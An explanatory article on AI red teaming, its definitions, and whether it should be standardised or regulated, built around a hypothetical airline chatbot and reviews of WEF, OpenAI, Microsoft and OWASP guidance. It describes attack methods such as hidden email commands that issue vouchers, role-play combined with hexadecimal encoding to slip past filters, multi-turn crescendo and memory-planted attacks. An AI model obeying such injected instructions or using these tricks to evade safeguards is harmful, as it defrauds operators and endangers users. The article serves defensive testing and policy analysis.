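# Whether red teaming of AI should be standardised or regulated, and how the World Economic Forum describes it

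## What red teaming of AI is, and what it means to standardise, regulate or certify it

Red teaming of artificial intelligence (AI) is open-ended testing in which people, or programs written for the purpose, try to make an AI system fail in ways an attacker or an unlucky user might cause. They look for answers the system should not give and actions it should not take, and report what they find to people who can fix the system. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely do it before release, and governments have written it into policy. People disagree about whether a standard or a law should specify who does it and how.

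The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it sent independent evaluators to attack classified systems and find their weak points. The term still has a narrow meaning in computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences.

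*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, but questioned whether AI has too many weaknesses for testers to find most of the serious ones. Few people outside the military and computer security knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to get the largest models to produce harmful content (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024).

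Red teaming changed in two ways when it moved from computer security to AI. First, a chatbot's output varies from run to run, because the software usually picks its words partly at random. A request that is refused now may get a full answer in an hour, and a tester who tries a trick only once will probably miss it if it works one time in twenty. Second, a chatbot can cause harm by what it says, without anyone hacking it. Gillespie and colleagues note that Air Canada was liable in 2024 for a false claim made by its customer-support chatbot.

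Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) also point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a small change to the code often closes an ordinary security hole, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They still want AI red teaming to grow out of the older security practice, since attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part contains AI.

Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argue in *AI Red Teaming* that people exaggerate the novelty of AI. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, an error in the order of operations that is often hard to reproduce. The case shows that old software could be erratic and lethal, but it applies less well to a chatbot, whose output varies even in normal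 use, so every test has to allow for that variation.

### One exercise, from threat model to retest

Suppose an airline wants a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model rented from a developer. It answers questions about fares, looks up bookings and can issue vouchers of up to €100. Before launch, the airline gives six testers two weeks to attack it.

Red teamers start with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what access and means, and why. A fraudster might want vouchers, and a stalker who knows a passenger's name might want her flight number. Harm can also occur without an adversary, as when an honest customer asks about refunds and is told a rule that the airline does not have. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, recommend a starting hypothesis for each area of testing: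 "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

The next step is to decide what the testers can access. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what it is capable of, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the finished product shows what customers will encounter. The airline gives testers the finished chatbot, connected to a copy of the booking system filled with invented passengers, and lets two testers read the hidden instructions it has written for the model. Both sides sign rules of engagement, a practice taken from computer security, which put the live booking system off limits.

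One tester then poses as an airline supervisor, another splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and a third pastes in an email with a hidden command to issue a voucher. A program rewrites the promising prompts in hundreds of variants. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and found that some testers on a time limit kept returning to one area of risk because harmful output came easily there. To keep its testers from doing the same, the airline assigns each threat model to two named people.

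Someone must now judge the outputs. Giving the fraudster a voucher is plainly a failure, but two judges may well disagree about a reply that a refund is "very likely". *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, is partly about who gets to define bad behaviour. At OpenAI, staff compare each example with existing policy, and where no policy applies they have to decide whether to write one.

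The team grades severity separately from frequency. If the voucher trick works in three runs out of twenty and the stalker gets the flight number in one, the team grades the voucher trick medium, because the airline loses €100 each time, and the flight number leak high, because a single leak could put a person in danger. For each finding, its report gives the exact prompt and reply, the category, the grade and the reasons for the grade, which are the elements that Ahmad and colleagues list. The company decides whether outsiders see the report. Organisers published specific examples of harmful output for only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

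To fix these problems, the airline can reword the model's instructions. This may stop the voucher trick, but it would be rash to rely on it to protect flight numbers. Sinha and colleagues advise putting layers of defence around a model, because nobody can make one fully secure. Here, the airline can make the booking system require a code before it releases anything. The testers then rerun the old prompts many times and try new ones, because a repair can create another weakness.

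The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes two examples in its 2023 brief *What is red teaming?* OpenAI reused the prompts that testers had written for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Another model generated similar prompts from them, which gave OpenAI a test it could repeat easily. At Microsoft, more than 20 specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model. Later, in weekly sprints, more than 50 tested the Bing chatbot built on it.

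If the last round finds nothing, the airline still cannot conclude that the system has no weaknesses. Red teaming can only prove that weaknesses exist, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses. Six other testers might have found another one.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

The airline could have paid for other kinds of examination, which people often run together with red teaming.

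A benchmark is a fixed set of test items scored the same way for every system. For instance, the airline could test each supplier's system on the same 500 questions about fare rules and compare their percentage scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* makes a similar distinction between benchmarks, used for replicable comparison, and red teaming, used for adversarial probing and for risks that nobody has listed yet. For example, when OpenAI tested speech in its GPT-4o model, testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice. A benchmark would catch this only if its writer had already thought of it.

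In a penetration test, experts with permission try to break into a computer system within an agreed scope. They might spend a week testing the airline's booking server, find it secure, and never learn that the chatbot gives vouchers to anyone who claims to be a supervisor.

An audit examines whether an organisation or system meets stated criteria. The auditor checks whether the airline tested before launch, who approved the result and whether anyone fixed the faults, and may use the red team's report as evidence. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from older security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people may share less about possible weaknesses if it is treated as one. This matters for proposals to make red teaming compulsory, because a test whose result goes to a regulator feels much like an audit to the staff who must cooperate with it.

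### Three definitions that do not match

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, contained the best-known official definition (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). That definition differs from those of the two CISA officials and the Frontier Model Forum on both of the points that a rule would have to settle.

| Definition | Who tests | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|
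| Executive order | Most often dedicated red teams, often in collaboration with developers | Flaws and vulnerabilities, among them harmful or discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse |
| CISA (Spring and Bawa) | A third party | Problems of safety or security; red teaming is a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Left open | Harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure |

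Suppose the airline's own staff discover that the chatbot gives curt answers to customers with foreign-sounding names. Under the order's wording, this discriminatory output is a finding, and the Frontier Model Forum's phrase "harmful outputs" probably covers it too. By Spring and Bawa's definition, the staff have not done red teaming, because they are not a third party. Even if outsiders had made the discovery, it might not count, because a curt reply is hard to fit under the NIST definitions of safety and security that the two officials cite. In those definitions, safety concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment, and security concerns resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts.

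Suppose outside testers find that the chatbot cannot handle a booking for two passengers. That is a limitation, so the order's definition covers it, but the other two do not clearly cover it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, observed that the order had made red teaming an umbrella term for many kinds of test, some of them not adversarial, and warned against treating them as the same thing.

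The Frontier Model Forum does not say outright who does the testing, but its examples include Microsoft's employees, outside experts recruited by OpenAI, and a language model that Google DeepMind used to attack another. In its later taxonomy, the Forum uses the order's wording. Practitioners have not settled on a definition either. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, people from universities, government and companies generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, and acknowledged that no best practices for it existed. An airline's claim that it red-teamed its chatbot may therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

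### Standard, legal duty, certification, accreditation

Suppose somebody wants every airline to test its chatbot properly. There are several ways to give that word some force.

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets out how to do or measure something. A standard for red teaming chatbots might require a written threat model, twenty runs of every prompt and a report in a set format. An airline that uses a chatbot may ignore the standard unless a law or a contract, such as its insurance policy, makes it binding.

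A legislature or a regulator can make red teaming a legal duty. It could require the airline to red-team before launch and fine it for failing to. Such a law can exist without a standard, in which case the airline decides how much testing is enough and defends that decision to the regulator afterwards.

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process, firm or person meets a standard. The certificate might cover the chatbot, the airline's procedure for testing it, the firm that supplied the six testers, or each tester individually. A passenger should draw very different conclusions from each, since a certified tester can still miss the leak of flight numbers. Certification also requires an existing standard, because without one the certificate gives only the certifier's opinion.

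In accreditation, a recognised body confirms that a certifier or testing firm is competent to do its work. Conformity assessment is the procedure the airline would use to show that its chatbot meets the requirements of a law or standard, and it may involve certificates and accredited testers.

Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming is concrete enough to build regulation on, or is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". There are four positions on this question. Some people think red teaming should stay voluntary, with the airline and its supplier testing as they see fit. Others want a common technical standard first, so that red-team reports are roughly comparable. A third group would make red teaming a legal duty, because a company in a hurry can skip optional testing. A fourth group thinks lawmakers should stop treating red teaming as the thing to mandate.

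## How the World Economic Forum describes red teaming

The World Economic Forum is an international organisation based near Geneva, known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. It does not make laws or technical standards. It writes its papers on AI largely for managers, who often decide whether a company tests its systems and how much it spends on testing. The Forum recommends red teaming to them and wants governments to promote a shared definition of it. It has also suggested certifying AI models, but it assigns that work to auditors and does not connect them with red teams.

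The Forum wrote most of these papers with a partner, usually a consulting firm such as IBM Consulting, Accenture or Capgemini. In a standard disclaimer, it endorses the process behind a paper but adds that the results do not necessarily represent its views.

### Diverse red teams and separate auditors

In April 2023, more than 100 researchers, executives, officials and others met for three days at the Presidio in San Francisco to discuss generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Two months later the Forum published their 30 recommendations as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023).

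The sixth recommendation calls for diverse red teams, with a mix of genders, backgrounds, experiences and perspectives, at every stage from a model's design to its release. This could help with the airline chatbot, because a tester with a foreign-sounding name is more likely than her colleagues to notice that it gives her curt answers. But a diverse team can still lack independence. If all six testers work for the manager who promised a launch date, their different backgrounds will not protect them from pressure to finish early. The recommendation leaves open whether the testers may be employees.

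The World Economic Forum's definition also leaves out the attacker. It describes red teaming as critical analysis that looks for "potential weaknesses, vulnerabilities and areas for improvement". Under this definition, people who criticised a chatbot's design document without typing a prompt could claim to have red teamed it.

In Recommendation 13, the participants propose a stricter, step-by-step review of AI models and products before and after launch, similar to the checks in clinical trials or car manufacturing. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the process to keep evaluations uniform. The participants add that certification or licensing could help limit the risks. Licensing would usually be more restrictive, because a company without a required licence cannot legally sell the product at all.

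Recommendation 6 does not mention auditors, and Recommendation 13 does not mention red teams. Combining them would take some work. A clinical trial follows a protocol that the researchers fix in advance, and a uniform evaluation gives every model the same tests, whereas a red team is useful largely because it tries things the previous team did not. An agency could still require every company to hire a red team and let the testers choose the attacks, but it would then need a way to judge whether they had done the job well.

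### A safety measure without an agreed meaning

The participants' first recommendation was that experts should define and standardise the vocabulary of AI evaluation, which would make standards and regulations easier to write. Red teaming still had no standard definition in January 2024, when the Forum and IBM Consulting published the *Presidio AI Framework* (2024). The framework gives red teaming as an example of a safety measure that people understand differently.

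They do not supply a definition themselves. They list what testers should look for in a foundation model, the general-purpose kind on which companies build products such as the airline's chatbot:

- prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains a hostile command, like the email that told the chatbot to issue a voucher;
- leaking, in which the model reveals confidential text, such as its hidden instructions;
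- jailbreaking, in which a user gets the model to ignore its safety rules;
- hallucination, in which the model makes up facts;
- output that contains personal information or someone else's intellectual property;
- toxic content.

The World Economic Forum says red teaming works for known vulnerabilities but cautions that it may miss unknown risks, especially before a model reaches a mass audience. The Frontier Model Forum takes almost the opposite view, since it values red teaming for finding unknown risks.

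The two bodies seem to be thinking of different exercises. Testers who work through six headings will mostly find failures that fit under them, and GPT-4o's imitation of a user's voice doesn't clearly fit under any. Testers who can follow their curiosity are more likely to find a failure like that. But six people will try far fewer things in two weeks than a million customers will, so the caution still applies to them, though with less force.

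The framework places red teaming in the building phase, while the developer is still training and checking the model. This follows "shift left", a software engineering principle of testing earlier in a product's life, when faults are cheaper to fix. As an example of a late, expensive fix, the Forum describes a person asking a developer to delete her data from a finished model, which the developer may then have to retrain.

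Early testing is not enough for the airline. The developer cannot discover the voucher trick during training, because the model cannot issue vouchers until the airline connects it to the booking system. For the later phase, in which a company adapts a model to its own use, the framework highlights two other measures, monitoring for drift (a gradual change in the model's performance) and watermarking (marking output as AI-generated), neither of which would stop the fraudster. However, the Forum highlights only two measures per phase to save space, leaves specific applications out of the paper's scope, and accepts that automated red teaming can also take place later. The participants at the Presidio summit had asked for red teaming all the way to release, which suits the airline better.

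The framework also distinguishes two groups of people who check models. Validators work inside the organisation that creates or adapts the model, while auditors come from outside and pursue certification. The Forum does not say whether auditors should attack the model or only read the validators' reports. Auditors may have little choice, since the developer decides how much of the model outsiders can see. According to the framework, a fully closed model is hard to audit, but outsiders can help find weaknesses in a model they can reach through a programming interface.

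### Red teaming for managers

In June 2025 the Forum's website carried a short introduction to red teaming, *What is 'red teaming' and how can it lead to safer AI?*, by Kaushal Rathi and Mandanna Appanderanda Nanaiah, who both manage responsible-AI work at Infosys, an Indian technology services company. The article describes red teaming much more fully than the Forum's own papers of 2023 and 2024, but it is a mistake to quote it as the Forum's position. Under its disclaimer, which is stronger than the one in the Forum's papers, the views are the author's alone and not the Forum's.

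The main advice is to write a safety policy before anyone writes a prompt. The company first lists and ranks what could go wrong with its particular system and users. It then defines acceptable and unacceptable behaviour for each kind of risk, with thresholds that testers can measure. For example, an airline might decide that its chatbot fails if it states a refund rule that does not exist, but passes if it sends the customer to the page with the rules. Testers then know which behaviour to try to provoke, and two judges are less likely to disagree about a reply that a refund is "very likely".

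The company then attacks the system with both programs and people. The simplest programs run through a stock of prepared prompts. More advanced ones use a second AI model as the attacker, which rewords a refused prompt and tries again until the target complies. Rathi and Nanaiah name two such methods, PAIR and TAP, and recommend this approach for "crescendo" attacks, which begin with harmless questions and escalate over several turns. They want people to look for attacks that no program would produce, such as planting malicious text where an AI agent's email-scanning tool will read it, which they consider hard for automated systems to do alone.

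Many attacks combine simple tricks. A user who wants to steal a car can ask the model to play a safety engineer and explain, hypothetically, how someone might start one without a key. The user can also write the request in hexadecimal code so that a filter for dangerous words doesn't detect any. Using both tricks makes the request even harder to recognise. Other attacks hide instructions in an image or audio file.

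Rathi and Nanaiah also tell companies to keep testing. They cite a Duke University paper in which the same prompts succeeded more often in February 2025 than in January, and conclude that teams should repeat critical tests with each release and from different time zones. They say some risk will remain even then, and the company has to decide regularly whether to accept it.

The World Economic Forum illustrates its advice with a technology manufacturer that wanted red teaming for an AI system it was about to give to all its staff. According to the Forum, the exercise showed that ordinary users with no bad intentions can also expose faults, and that people disagree about what counts as unsafe, for instance when a speech model responds in a complicated situation.

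### How well the advice holds up

Writing the policy first is sensible, because a team that decides afterwards what counted as a failure can make almost any result look good. Rathi and Nanaiah add that a policy makes results comparable across rounds of testing. That is true within one company, as long as its policy stays the same, but it does not help anyone compare two companies. Suppose a second airline's policy allows the chatbot to say that a refund is "very likely", while the first airline's policy forbids it. The same hundred conversations could then produce twelve failures under the first policy and three under the second, and passengers could learn nothing about the chatbots from the difference.

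A policy can also lead testers to overlook risks that its writers did not foresee. Rathi and Nanaiah allow for this by advising companies to adapt their policies as grey areas appear. Still, a manager who takes "policy first" too literally may check thoroughly only for risks that the company already knew about.

Rathi and Nanaiah's division of labour between programs and people is less convincing. They assign depth, meaning endless variations of known attacks, to automated methods, and breadth, meaning the search for new attacks, to people. Microsoft's red team, by contrast, credits automation with coverage. The disagreement is partly about words, because a program that tries 10,000 prompts on 50 subjects goes deep if one counts types of attack and broad if one counts subjects. But the choice affects how a company spends its money. If the airline leaves breadth to its six testers, they may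 keep returning to the easiest target, like some of the testers in Feffer and colleagues' review, whereas a program would keep testing the other 49 subjects. The email attack that Rathi and Nanaiah assign to people also looks more like depth, since the tester has to understand how one tool passes text to another.

The World Economic Forum's example of the manufacturer does not prove much. The Forum does not name the company or say how many people tested the system, how many prompts they tried, how many failures they found or how many the company repaired. The lesson about well-meaning users is plausible and fits the example of the honest airline customer who receives a false refund rule. It fits less well with the Forum's own definition, in which red teams imitate attackers' strategies.

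The article is weakest on the law. Rathi and Nanaiah cite Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, but not Article 55, which explicitly requires adversarial testing for the most capable general-purpose models. They also suggest that companies comply with emerging regulations by red teaming, but testing alone cannot make a company compliant. If the airline's testers discover that the chatbot gives out flight numbers and the airline launches it anyway, the airline has done its red teaming and has a document showing that it knew about the flaw, but the chatbot is as insecure as before.

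The article also does not discuss who should check the testers. It mentions auditors only as possible readers of the company's documentation. A manager choosing between red teaming firms will find nothing in it about their qualifications, independence or past results.

The paper is a short introduction for people who may never have ordered such a test. Many companies are at that stage. In a survey of 1,500 companies by Accenture and Stanford University, which the Forum published in September 2025, 81% were in the first two of four stages of responsible-AI practice and fewer than 1% were in the last. A company in the first stage will gain more from a written policy and a second round of tests than from a discussion of accreditation. This excuses most of the paper's omissions, but not its remark about compliance, because beginners are the readers most likely to believe it.

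### Promises, claims and evidence

The survey comes from *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), a playbook that the World Economic Forum wrote with Accenture. It contains nine "plays", each with advice for companies and for governments. Red teaming appears twice, both times in the eighth play, which is about technology. The Forum advises companies to support their red teams with software, so that testing keeps up with new risks. It advises governments to promote shared definitions of red teaming, along with bias checks and other tests.

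The Forum defines these terms because it wants different companies' testing tools to exchange data through common programming interfaces. If the airline's tool sends an attack success rate of 15% to its supplier's tool, both must count attempts and successes in the same way. This brings the Forum close to the people who want a common technical standard, although it is asking for a shared vocabulary and not a rule on how much testing is enough. The definitions came more than two years after the Presidio summit asked for precise terms.

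A more useful idea for judging red teams appears elsewhere in the playbook, in a table that does not mention them. The Forum sorts what companies tell the public about responsible AI into commitments, claims and evidence. Applied to the airline, the scheme looks like this:

| Type | What the airline might offer | Weakness, according to the Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A promise to red-team every chatbot before launch | Few companies take part, and they keep their promises unevenly |
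| Claim | Its own published report on the exercise | Companies may flatter themselves, and reports are hard to compare |
| Evidence | A certificate from an outside body | Certifiers use different methods, and certificates cost money to obtain and renew |

Under this scheme, a company's report on its own red teaming is only a claim, however detailed it is. But a certificate need not cover red teaming either. The World Economic Forum gives the example of Anthropic, which the firm Schellman certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work. An airline could obtain such a certificate honestly and still have a chatbot that leaks flight numbers.

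The Forum also concludes that voluntary commitments alone are not enough. It discusses the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI, and the reporting scheme that followed in 2025, whose first reports varied in detail and openness. It accepts that governments may need to make reporting compulsory in some cases. But it advises them to study what companies already do, partly because this can prevent unnecessary regulation where enough companies manage their risks well. Supporters of either voluntary red teaming or a legal duty could therefore cite the playbook.

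The Forum offers one useful rule for testing inside a company, which is to keep the people who deliver an AI system separate from those who check it. The airline's chatbot team would then not check its own product, though the checkers would still work for the airline. The Forum also mentions a proposal by experts at MIT and Stanford to let outside users report flaws and follow what the developer does about them.

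### Agents that act as well as talk

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), which it wrote with Capgemini, devotes only two words to red teaming, although an attacker who fools an AI agent can make it do things as well as say them. An agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. The airline's chatbot resembles one in that it can issue vouchers.

The chapter on evaluation relies on methods other than red teaming. A supplier first screens an agent's basic abilities, partly with benchmarks such as AgentBench, which tests agents in games and on web pages. The agent then works in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment it will work in, where it can do no damage. After that it does real work under close supervision and goes into full use only when it has proved reliable. Logs record its actions throughout. The suggested measures include the share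 of tasks it completes, the time it takes and the kinds of errors it makes.

An agent can score very well on these measures and still be easy to attack. Suppose the airline's agent handles 980 out of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly but obeys every email that contains a hidden order to issue a voucher. Its success rate is 98%, but that will fall once fraudsters learn of the weakness and exploit it. The Forum warns of this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, in an earlier chapter. It also admits that benchmarks usually consist of fixed tasks in unchanging surroundings. But its chapter on evaluation does not recommend that anyone test an agent by attacking it as a fraudster would.

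Red teaming appears later, in a table of minimum safeguards for all agents. Under "testing and validation", the Forum lists sandbox runs, filters and third-party audits, and gives code review and red teaming in brackets as kinds of audit. Classing red teaming as an audit is odd, because Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning against doing so. The table's scope is also odd. If it really applies to every agent, it includes the robot vacuum cleaner that the paper uses as a case study, and the Forum probably did not mean to require red teaming for every such device. After the table, the Forum again asks for sandbox or pilot tests before launch, but it does not repeat the demand for outside audits.

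There is still a good argument for the Forum's emphasis. A red team leaves after two weeks, while logs and supervision continue for as long as the agent works. If a fraudster invents a new trick in the third month, a log can reveal it and a limit on vouchers can keep the loss small. A company with little money might reasonably pay for these safeguards first. But it would then discover some weaknesses only when criminals exploited them, which red teaming is supposed to prevent.

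The Forum's later texts put more emphasis on controlling the whole system. In March 2026, the World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants*, a web article with the same disclaimer as Rathi and Nanaiah's, argued that companies must assess the security of an agent's full architecture, not just the model. It recommended logging, evaluation and auditability, but did not mention red teaming. The argument applies to the airline, which protects flight numbers best in the booking system. It also corrects the impression from 2024 that most testing belongs in the developer's laboratory.

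The World Economic Forum published *AI Agents in Action* (2026) two months later. The playbook centres on a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. For each use of an agent, a company writes down what the agent may do, who is responsible for it and what evidence is required before launch. The evidence includes test suites, criteria for success and thresholds that the agent must reach before it receives more freedom. The airline could, for instance, keep the limit at €100 until the agent had resisted a set number of attempts to steal vouchers.

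A red-team report would fit well into such a profile, and a named person would have to sign off the resulting decision. The company would still choose the tests and set the pass mark. The World Economic Forum also gives a reason to be careful with certificates, which is that several agents working together may break the company's rules even if each one is certified. A team that tested the booking agent and the refund agent only separately could miss a fraud that needs both.

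### What a regulator would still have to decide

The World Economic Forum's 2023 call for diversity in red teaming left the choice of testers to whoever runs the exercise. The red-teaming playbook from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gives the method to communities instead. With UNESCO's approach, a passengers' association testing an airline's AI system could decide for itself which harms to look for, and might well start with curt answers to people with foreign-sounding names. However, it would have less access than the airline's own testers and no power to make the airline fix anything.

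In its 2025 governance report, the International Telecommunication Union calls red teaming essential in critical sectors. This ties the need for testing to the harm a failure could cause, so a system that helps direct air traffic would come well before a chatbot that explains baggage fees.

A regulator could write much of a red-teaming rule for airlines from the Forum's texts alone. The rule would require an airline to write a safety policy, test its AI systems from design to release with a mixed group of people and some software, keep the testers separate from the builders, repeat the tests after every update, and have a named manager accept the remaining risk. Few people in the field would object to any of this as advice.

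The regulator would then have to settle the harder questions without the Forum's help: whether the airline's own staff may do the testing, how many successful attacks are too many, and who is competent to judge the testers. Two airlines could follow all the Forum's advice, one using six junior employees and the other six experienced outsiders, and both could truthfully tell passengers that they had red-teamed their chatbots.

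## The case for leaving red teaming to voluntary practice

Supporters of voluntary red teaming accept that two airlines may use the same words to describe very different tests of their chatbots. They think a rule that made both airlines test the same way would do more harm than good, partly because attackers invent tricks faster than officials can revise a procedure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused illegal requests that testers typed, but often complied when they wrote the instructions across a picture. A rule drafted when chatbots accepted only text would have required only typed tests, which this model would mostly have passed.

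A fixed procedure also lets developers prepare for the test. If a regulator published 200 prompts that every airline chatbot had to refuse, suppliers could train their models to refuse those 200, and a fraudster would write a different one. Even a rule that specified only the tools would narrow what testers look for. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this to testing security at a bank. Lockpicks help a tester get through a locked door, but they may give her away if she is trying to talk her way past the staff. If the bank is mostly worried about people talking their way in, sending testers with lockpicks may make it feel safer than it is.

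Testers also find things they were not told to look for. While probing GPT-4, OpenAI's outside testers discovered that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encode a message for another to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review written for governments, calls this freedom to adapt to each system a key advantage of red teaming over benchmarks.

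Finally, companies have their own reasons to test. The airline loses €100 whenever the voucher trick works, and since the Air Canada case it knows it may have to pay for a refund rule its chatbot made up. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticise voluntary commitments but grant that such commitments let companies try different approaches and aim at something other than minimising legal risk. This matters for red teaming because a company that tests to protect itself should want to find more faults than one that tests to satisfy a regulator.

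Large developers already run their own red teams voluntarily and invite outsiders to test their products before a launch. Some pay bug bounties to strangers who report faults, and some publish system cards, which describe a product's tests and known weaknesses. Customers such as the airline hire specialist firms or use free software. In 2023, 15 companies promised the White House that they would red-team their new models with employees and outsiders, and Apple joined them in 2024.

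### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company decides which questions about a model are most pressing, then looks for people who can answer them. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images and on bias in how the model depicts people. It also considers testers' ages, locations and languages. An airline using this method might hire a former fraud investigator and a speaker of the main language on its busiest foreign route.

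OpenAI can give testers a model at any of four stages. Before launch, they can test it without safeguards, with some safeguards, or with safeguards in both the model and the system around it. Only the fourth stage, after launch, is certain to include everything that protects the public, such as the systems that detect abuse and enforce the company's policies, but by then the public is already using the product. How testers access the model also affects what they find. A programming interface lets them send thousands of prompts, while the ordinary app shows them what a customer would see.

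After the exercise, OpenAI turns some of the findings into tests that it can repeat with little effort. For DALL-E 3, it built one from its testers' prompts. In that product, a language model rewrites each request before the image generator receives it, so a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model had refused each bad request or made it harmless. The airline could turn the supervisor trick into a similar test and run a few hundred versions of it after every update. Unscripted work can therefore lead to a fixed test, although the test will only cover problems that somebody has already found.

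Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red teaming. It takes a lot of time and money, so smaller organisations may not manage it on the same scale as larger ones. Testers can suffer psychological harm from the material they read. A newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks, and early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models become more expert, fewer people will be able to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

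They also conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. This makes it harder to cite OpenAI's method as a reason to leave developers alone. The airline's testers may report that the voucher trick works in three runs out of twenty, but under a purely voluntary system the airline decides whether that is too often.

### What Microsoft learned from more than 100 products

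Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to begin with the damage a system could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. A model used to summarise patient records deserves more attention than the same model used to help someone write a story.

One of their eight lessons is that red teaming is not benchmarking, because a benchmark measures only kinds of harm that people have already defined. In one operation, the team got a language model to comply by telling it that nobody would get hurt, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to create an automated telephone scammer that could hold a conversation. Testing the model alone with a list of questions would not have shown how well the parts worked together.

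Another lesson is that the work never ends. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will extract it. Developers should therefore try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. A skilled fraudster who needs two days to obtain a €100 voucher will probably find another target, but a stalker may be willing to spend two days getting a flight number. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which would be hard to fit into a rule that required one test before launch.

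Some of Microsoft's evidence supports the opposite view, however. Its team found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. One video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, which could have given an attacker access to internal systems. A regulator would not have to keep up with the latest research to require companies to update old software and try well-known jailbreaks. Supporters of voluntary practice can reply that companies would then do only what was required. That could happen, but it favours voluntary practice only if companies do more without requirements.

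Bullwinkel and colleagues say regulation can make attacks more expensive by requiring strict security practices, and they do not argue against rules in general. They ask how red teaming should be standardised so that organisations can explain their methods and findings to one another, and add that individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

### OWASP's advice to buyers

The airline does not have a red team like Microsoft's, so it will probably hire one. In February 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. The guide covers both testing firms and automated tools, and is meant to help buyers tell serious testing from a packaged set of jailbreaks.

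Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the signs OWASP tells buyers to look for. A good vendor writes tests for the customer's own system and finds something new with them, while a weak one passes off stock jailbreaks as original work. A stock collection won't include a prompt about a particular airline's vouchers, for example, and the model's supplier may already have trained it to refuse everything in the collection.

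OWASP also expects attacks that run over several turns. A fraudster may first get the chatbot to agree that supervisors can approve exceptions, and only later claim to be a supervisor. If a system remembers earlier sessions, an attacker can plant an instruction in one session and use it in a later one. A vendor will miss both attacks if it sends only single prompts, or if it reads the chatbot's replies but never checks what the chatbot did with its tools. OWASP treats the second failing as another bad sign.

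The results should also be reproducible, since a buyer who can't replay an attack can't reliably tell a lasting weakness from a fluke or check that a repair worked. OWASP therefore wants logs detailed enough to replay every step, and plain measures such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. It warns against scores from vendors that don't explain how they graded severity, and against any promise of complete coverage. People, not only software, should verify the most serious findings.

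The German testing firm usd, in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), calls the guide solid but finds its division between simple and advanced systems too broad. The airline's customer-service chatbot supports this criticism, since it sounds simple but can look up bookings and issue vouchers. The firm also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence, though the firm has an interest in saying this because it sells testing by human experts.

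OWASP's criteria are a good example of what voluntary practice can produce, since nobody has to follow them. But OWASP also wants its red-teaming project to provide a standardised methodology, so its work could support the case for a common standard just as much.

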